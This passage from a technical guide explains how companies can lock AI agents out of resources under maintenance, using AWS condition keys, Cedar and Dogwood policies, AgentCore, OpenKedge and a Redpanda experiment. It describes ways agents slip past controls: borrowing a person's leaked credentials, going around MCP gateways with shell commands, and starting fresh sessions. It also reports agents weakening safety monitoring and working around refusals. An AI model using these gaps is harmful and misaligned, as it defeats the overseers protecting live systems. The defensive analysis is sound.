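Suppose Dana's company has none of the earlier locks and has instead told its agent never to change a resource with a maintenance label. Dana labels orders-db with CHG-1042, and the alert fires.

The agent may well read the label and leave the database's configuration unchanged. But Dana has not labelled the disk or the application, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly could still delete the disk and deploy the release. Written instructions have the same gaps in coverage as technical locks, and the agent may also disobey them.

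The AWS and Kubernetes locks would stop the edit and the deletion only if the requests arrived under the agent's own identity. PocketOS shows how that condition can fail. If Dana has left a key for the `db-maintenance` role in a file that the agent can read, the agent could use it to get past the lock. Before relying on the lock, the company should search the agent's machine for such keys and replace permanent keys with credentials that expire after a few hours. It should do the same for the emergency override's credentials.

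The agent should also not have permission to change the label or the policy, even if its instructions never mention them. OpenAI said some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026.

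## 2026: Rules that restrict agents and let people work

The locks on AWS and Kubernetes exempt the `db-maintenance` role or group so that Dana can keep working. If the agent uses Dana's credentials, it gets the same exemption, because the policy engine cannot distinguish its requests from hers when both come from the same principal. By 2026, cloud providers and researchers were writing rules specifically for agents, but such rules work only if the system can identify an agent's requests.

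### Giving the agent its own identity

Agents often run with a person's credentials by default. A coding agent on a developer's laptop uses whatever AWS credentials the laptop is configured to use, as AWS explains on its security blog. Developers' roles tend to have broad permissions because companies trust developers to use them carefully. An agent with the same role has the same permissions but lacks the developer's judgement, and it can send thousands of requests in seconds.

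The basic remedy is to give agents a separate role with fewer permissions than people have. AWS suggests tagging these roles, for example with `Usage: Agent`, so that administrators can find them all. On Kubernetes, the agent can have its own service account. The existing maintenance locks then block the agent without any change to their rules.

A company that writes its own agent software can also narrow the permissions for each task. The software asks AWS for a temporary session under the agent's role and attaches a session policy. AWS allows only what both the role and the session policy permit, so a session policy can only remove permissions. The agent could investigate the alert in a read-only session, and the software would not open a session that can edit orders-db unless the agent proposed an edit.

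Tags can also describe the caller. According to AWS, the condition key `aws:PrincipalTag` holds a tag on the caller's role or current session. If the company's software tags every agent session with `AccessType: AI`, one policy statement can deny changes to labelled resources for all agents, whatever their roles. A session without the tag would be treated as a person's, so a stricter company could instead tag people's sessions and deny these changes to any session without that tag. Neither version stops an agent that has the credentials for Dana's own session, because the session's tags apply to anyone who uses it.

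### AWS keys that mark an agent's requests

AWS can distinguish some of the agent's requests from Dana's even when both use the same role. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools. An MCP server offers the agent a set of tools and turns each call into a request to some other system. AWS launched four MCP servers of its own in preview in late 2025, and AWS has since introduced two condition keys that these servers add to each request they pass on:

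- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any MCP server that AWS manages.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

Callers can't forge these keys, because AWS adds them itself. This statement uses the first one to keep agents away from labelled servers and disks:

```json
{
  "Sid": "DenyAgentToolsDuringMaintenance",
  "Effect": "Deny",
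  "Action": [
    "ec2:StopInstances",
    "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "ec2:DetachVolume",
    "ec2:DeleteVolume",
    "ec2:CreateTags",
    "ec2:DeleteTags"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Null": { "aws:ResourceTag/maintenance": "false" },
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

The statement doesn't exempt `db-maintenance`. Dana can still detach the disk from the AWS console, but an agent using Dana's role is denied if it goes through one of these servers. If Dana wants an agent to help with the maintenance, the agent needs its own role and an exemption.

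A company that runs its own MCP server doesn't get the keys automatically. It has to change the server's code to tag each session, then deny requests with that tag in a separate statement. The server sets the tag, so anyone who can change the server's code can leave the tag out.

The larger weakness is that many agents can also run shell commands. If the agent deletes the disk with AWS's command-line tool, the request goes to EC2 without passing through an MCP server, so it carries neither key and the statement above doesn't apply. AWS therefore relies on narrow roles to limit such requests and recommends taking general-purpose tools away from agents that don't need them.

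Some rules meant to restrict agents could block too little or too much. Companies could once block agents by denying permissions specific to AWS's MCP server, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. According to AWS, those permissions no longer have any effect, so an old deny statement that uses them now blocks nothing. One of AWS's sample policies would block people as well as agents. It denies Kubernetes service operations if `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is not equal to the approved server's name, but that key is missing when a person calls the service directly, and `StringNotEquals` is true when a key is missing. A version in another AWS post avoids this by denying operations only if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is also true.

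### A maintenance rule in Cedar

AWS's condition keys work only on AWS. Companies that want one set of rules for everything an agent does can use a general policy language such as Cedar, which several agent systems published in 2026 use. AWS created Cedar and contributed it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in late 2025, according to InfoQ (2026).

A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a request as having a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which holds other facts such as the time. Cedar allows the request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. A matching `forbid` rule therefore overrides any `permit` rule, as an explicit deny does on AWS.

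This rule stops agents from changing anything under maintenance:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal in Role::"Agent",
  action in Action::"Change",
  resource
)
when {
  resource has openChange ||
  (resource has database && resource.database has openChange)
};
```

`Action::"Change"` groups the actions of editing settings, deleting disks and deploying releases. The `openChange` field holds the number CHG-1042 while Dana's maintenance is open. The last line covers resources that depend on a labelled database. If the company's records name orders-db as the application's database, the rule blocks the agent's release even though nobody has labelled the application. The rule doesn't apply to Dana, who isn't in the `Agent` role.

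The `has` checks are there because Cedar skips an entire rule if it reads a field that doesn't exist. This is safe for a `permit` rule, since the request loses a reason to be allowed, but a skipped `forbid` rule no longer blocks anything, so a misspelled field could disable the lock. Cedar's validator can catch such errors before the rule goes live if the administrator has given it a schema, which lists the fields each type of resource can have.

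### Where the policy engine gets the maintenance state

Cedar does not check orders-db directly. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) notes that Cedar is stateless and that companies often use it with an entity store, a collection of records about people and resources. Another program has to copy the maintenance label into that store, and if the label changes after the last copy, Cedar evaluates the rule against the old label.

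Suppose the program copies labels every five minutes, at 19:58, 20:03 and so on. If Dana labels orders-db at 20:00 and the agent sends an edit at 20:02, the store still has no open change for orders-db, so Cedar allows the edit. The delay is less harmful when Dana removes the label at 23:00, because it only makes the agent wait until 23:03.

The company can avoid most of the delay by having the enforcement point read the label from the resource for each request and pass it to Cedar. If that is too slow, it can at least refuse to act on old information:

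```cedar
forbid (
  principal in Role::"Agent",
  action in Action::"Change",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has labelAgeSeconds && context.labelAgeSeconds <= 30
};
```

This rule fails closed. It refuses the agent's change if the copy is more than 30 seconds old or its age is missing, so the agent can't change anything while the copying program is broken. That could be a nuisance on a day without maintenance, and 30 seconds may be too short for a company whose labels arrive slowly. Mondl and colleagues found in field tests that developers switch protections off entirely when the rules are too strict.

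The program that fills the store also needs protection. An agent that could write to the store could clear `openChange` without touching Dana's label.

### AgentCore and rules about an agent's history

Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, can enforce Cedar policies on an agent's tool calls. The calls go through a gateway, which checks each one against the policies before the tool runs. AWS announced a preview of the feature on 2 December 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), and its general availability in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

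Administrators can describe a rule in English and have AgentCore convert it to Cedar. They should test the result, because a policy can look right and still allow too much. Vatsa and colleagues had a language model write 200 policies and compared them with known correct versions. Direct generation matched in 132 cases. Their own method, in which a reviewer approves small pieces of the rule and a checking program tests the whole, matched in 178. The study did not test AgentCore's converter.

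In AgentCore's published examples, the "resource" in a rule is the gateway, and the database is only an argument of the tool call, so a rule written that way can't check whether the database has an open change. An administrator could forbid edits whose argument is "orders-db" and limit the rule to certain hours, since AgentCore supplies the current time. That would work for one evening, but somebody would have to write a new rule for each change record, and the rule would have no connection to Dana's label.

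A better option uses the agent's history. In August 2026, InfoQ reported on Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions about earlier events. Every valid Cedar policy also works in Dogwood. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how AgentCore records each tool call and its outcome, so that a rule can require an approval first or limit how often an action runs. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has an example that permits a money transfer only to an account the agent has looked up. The same pattern can make the agent check for maintenance before it edits a database:

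```text
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Db___update_settings",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:123456789012:gateway/ops"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1m
    AgentCore::Action::"Db___get_maintenance"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.database: context.input.database,
      output.status: "clear"
    }
};
```

The company would write a tool, `Db___get_maintenance`, to read the label. The rule permits an edit only if that tool reported the same database as clear within the past minute. An agent that skips the lookup or looks up a different database can't make the edit. The company must also permit the lookup and make sure no broader `permit` rule covers edits.

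The rule has a small gap, because Dana could add the label up to a minute after the lookup. A less obvious gap is that a "clear" answer still satisfies the rule even if the agent gets "open" 20 seconds later. Dogwood's `since` operator can close this gap by requiring that no "open" answer has arrived since the "clear" one.

AgentCore's history covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. AWS warns that an agent can get around a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. The maintenance rule doesn't have this problem, because a new session contains no lookup and the rule permits no edit without one. But Dana's work never appears in the agent's session, so Dogwood rules in AgentCore can't refer to it directly. For example, an administrator couldn't write "no agent may edit a database that a person has changed in the past hour".

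### OpenKedge's one-hour rule

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), published in April, contains almost exactly that rule. In this protocol, an agent proposes a change instead of making it, and the system compares the proposal with a shared log of what people and agents have done. If the system approves the change, it issues credentials valid for one action on one resource for a short time.

The sample rule is in Cedar. It forbids an agent's update if both of these conditions are true:

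- The resource's owner changed it less than 3,600 seconds ago.
- The agent's trust score, a number from 0 to 1, is below 0.8.

He and Yu wrote the rule for updates to a business's operating status, but a company could apply it to databases. Suppose Dana labels orders-db at 20:00, changes its settings at 20:10, waits for a long copy to finish, makes another change at 22:50 and removes the label at 23:00. The log records the two settings changes but not the label.

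| Agent's request | Time since Dana's last change | Trust score | Does the rule refuse it? | Is maintenance in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | a day | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 20:30 | 1,200 seconds | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 20:30 | 1,200 seconds | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 21:10 | 3,600 seconds | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 23:20 | 1,800 seconds | 0.5 | Yes | No |

The rule gives the right answer only in the second row. It is a reasonable way to stop an agent from immediately undoing a person's work when nobody has labelled anything. It fails as a maintenance lock because a recent change doesn't reliably show whether work is still going on. If Dana worked on the database directly and the log didn't record the changes, the hour would never start.

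The trust score causes a different problem, because the rule exempts an agent with an excellent record even though that agent may not know that Dana is halfway through a change. He and Yu give no formula for the score, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give one for a similar system. An agent starts with a score of 0.8. Each suspicious outcome multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1.

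With that formula, OpenKedge's rule would not apply to a new agent, which starts at 0.8, because the rule covers only scores below 0.8. One refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the rule would then apply. After 79 normal outcomes, the score would exceed 0.8 and the rule would stop applying. If harmless reads count as normal outcomes, an agent could reach that number in a few minutes, well before Dana had finished.

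A maintenance lock should therefore drop both conditions and test for the label. OpenKedge's short-lived credentials would still be useful alongside it, because an agent with permission only to restart one server couldn't delete the disk of orders-db, even if it misjudged the alert. But AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, so an agent could receive them at 19:55 and use them at 20:05. The label also has to block the request when the agent uses the credentials.

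#### OpenKedge's tests

He and Yu tested a prototype with simulated conflicts and outages. When a person proposed marking a business as open and an agent proposed closing it, the system rejected the agent's proposal. It also blocked an agent from terminating a server that the agent believed was unused, because AWS's records showed that other systems depended on it. In a third test, it stopped an agent from shrinking a cluster during peak traffic.

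A load test with 10,000 simultaneous proposals gave the same results each time He and Yu repeated it. Evaluating the policy took 11 milliseconds on average, and the prototype handled up to 3,200 changes per second. This kind of check is evidently fast enough for infrastructure work.

The safety tests are much weaker evidence. He and Yu designed the scenarios along with the system, and they report no failure rate, no comparison with ordinary permissions, and no test of the one-hour rule. The human won the test about opening hours because the system ranks people above agents, not because of a time limit. He and Yu acknowledge that people have to write the policies in advance and foresee what could go wrong.

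### The Jira and ServiceNow experiment

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured how much an enforcement point adds beyond written instructions. The researchers, who work for the data company Redpanda, placed a checking program between agents and their tools. Their prototype is a simplified version of Redpanda's production system.

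The program uses Cedar rules to allow a tool call, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. It can also remove records and fields from a tool's result before the agent receives it. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and a second policy can tighten those limits for a particular agent but never loosen them.

The agents worked on imitations of ServiceNow and the software task tracker Jira. Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks and ran each one three times under each of 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for 3,621 trials in total. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The main comparison used about 1,700 of the trials. In all of these the agent had six written rules about handling data, and in half it also had the checking program.

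A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, if the agent's answer contained an exact protected value, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. A language model judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task. A trial counted as "safe and useful" if the agent did the allowed work without a failure and without revealing a protected fact in paraphrase.

| Result | No rules | Written rules | Written rules and checking program |
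|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Agent completed a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules mainly affected the agents' final answers. Exact protected values appeared in 27.5% of answers without the rules and 3.7% with them, but the agents still read almost as much protected data and made most of the forbidden changes. With the checking program, the only remaining failures were two answers in which an agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual email format.

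Some tasks had many variants, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the effects with each group of related tasks counted equally. This gives better estimates, and the effects were still large. The program reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and increased safe and useful results by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). A second judge put that increase at 19.1 points.

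The share of tasks fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of the drop comes from 12 tasks that the policy was supposed to refuse or hold, which the judge always counted as unfulfilled. Only five of the 71 tasks needed no intervention, and agents fulfilled those 90% of the time. The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work, where most requests break no rule, but five tasks are too few to estimate its size.

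On 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who rephrased its requests after each reply. It caused failures in 74.9% of completed runs with written rules alone and in 0.9% with the program. Millstone and colleagues also had a model review the agent's answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed in 58.6% of trials because the review came after the agent had read the data or made the change.

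Because of a fault in the experiment, the imitation systems mishandled a search after the program had narrowed it in 116 trials of the main comparison. Leaving those trials out changes the reduction in failures only slightly, from 41.2 points to 40.5.

The row about forbidden changes matters most to Dana, but it is also where the program had the least to prevent. Agents with written rules completed a forbidden change in 5.5% of trials, and most failures involved agents reading data they should not have read. The forbidden changes were updates to simulated tickets, so the trials did not test disk deletion.

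Millstone and colleagues did not test production write controls or durable human approval, in which a system safely stores a held request and carries it out once somebody approves. Their prototype could hold a request but never resumed one. They also left out rules about earlier events. Approval matters for maintenance because Dana could label orders-db between the approval and the change, so the system would have to check again just before acting, as with a pipeline gate.

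### What the refusal message should contain

When a lock refuses the agent's edit, the agent receives some kind of message and chooses its next action partly on that basis. A message could explain the refusal:

> This request was refused because Dana is working on orders-db under CHG-1042 until about 23:00. Do not retry or try another route. Pass the alert to the on-call engineer.

Or it could be opaque:

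> Request failed.

Millstone and colleagues chose the opaque form, so their agents received a plain failure for a refused call and a "pending" status for a held one, without the rule's name or the reason. An explanation can help an attacker who controls the agent map the rules and look for a gap. It may also reveal protected information, since "you may not read this salary record" confirms that the record exists.

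Explanations can also contain instructions for getting past the lock. Karmada's refusal message includes advice to remove the protective label. If the rules are weak, even a lock holder's name can be useful to an agent. In Cayou's deletion guard, the agent could enter Dana's name as the approver.

One reason to explain a refusal is that most agents are trying to finish a legitimate task. An agent that receives only "Request failed" may treat the refusal as a fault and look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when a credential didn't match. If the refusal includes a reason and an end time, the agent can report that the alert must wait, and a person can decide whether it is urgent enough to interrupt Dana. An explanation also keeps engineers from mistaking the refusal for a missing permission.

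For maintenance, explaining the refusal seems better. The agent can usually read the label on orders-db anyway, so an opaque message would hide very little. Opaque refusals make more sense for secrets, which most of Millstone and colleagues' tasks involved. They used only opaque refusals, so they have no evidence on which kind makes agents behave better.

The explanation should still leave out the label's key, the exempt roles and the command that removes the lock. Administrators can find those in the log, where Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system records the exact reason for each refusal. The explanation should give the end time only as an estimate. If CHG-1042 overruns and the agent tries again at 23:00, the lock must still refuse it, regardless of the end time in the first message.

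### Checking at the agent's tools or at the resource

AgentCore and the program by Millstone and colleagues check requests as they leave the agent, while AWS permissions and Kubernetes admission rules check them as they arrive at the resource. Where a check runs determines what information it can use and which requests it can miss.

| | Check at the agent's tools | Check at the resource |
|---|---|---|
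| Requests it covers | Only those the agent sends through the checked tools | Every request to that interface, from agents, people and pipelines |
| How it identifies the agent | By the connection to the gateway | By the credentials on the request |
| What it can use | The tool's arguments and often the agent's earlier calls | The resource's current label and the caller's identity |
| What it can do | Allow, refuse, and in some systems hold a request or edit the answer | Usually only allow or refuse |
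| Typical gap | A shell command or another credential | An agent with an exempt person's credentials |

The two checks have nearly opposite gaps, so it makes sense to use both. If the agent borrows Dana's role but works through the gateway, the gateway can still refuse it as an agent. If it avoids the gateway but has its own role, AWS or Kubernetes refuses it. Only an agent that avoids the gateway and holds Dana's credentials gets past both checks, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

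Tool calls are particularly hard to check when an agent has shell access. A gateway can read the arguments of a tool called "delete disk", but a command that runs a script reveals little about what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records what it does. It keeps the results only if the policy allows every recorded action.

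In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could trace and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. It can't trace what happens inside an outside system such as a database, but it can block the connection. Blocking the connection to orders-db would cut off all access, including the reads the agent may need to diagnose the alert.

If the company can implement only one check for orders-db, that check should be at the resource, because Dana's work needs protection from every other principal, including a colleague who has forgotten about CHG-1042 and a pipeline that nobody thinks of as an agent. Adding a check at the tools can refuse the agent earlier and with a better explanation.

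Neither check replaces limits on the agent's own database account, which still has to be read-only or suspended until Dana has finished.
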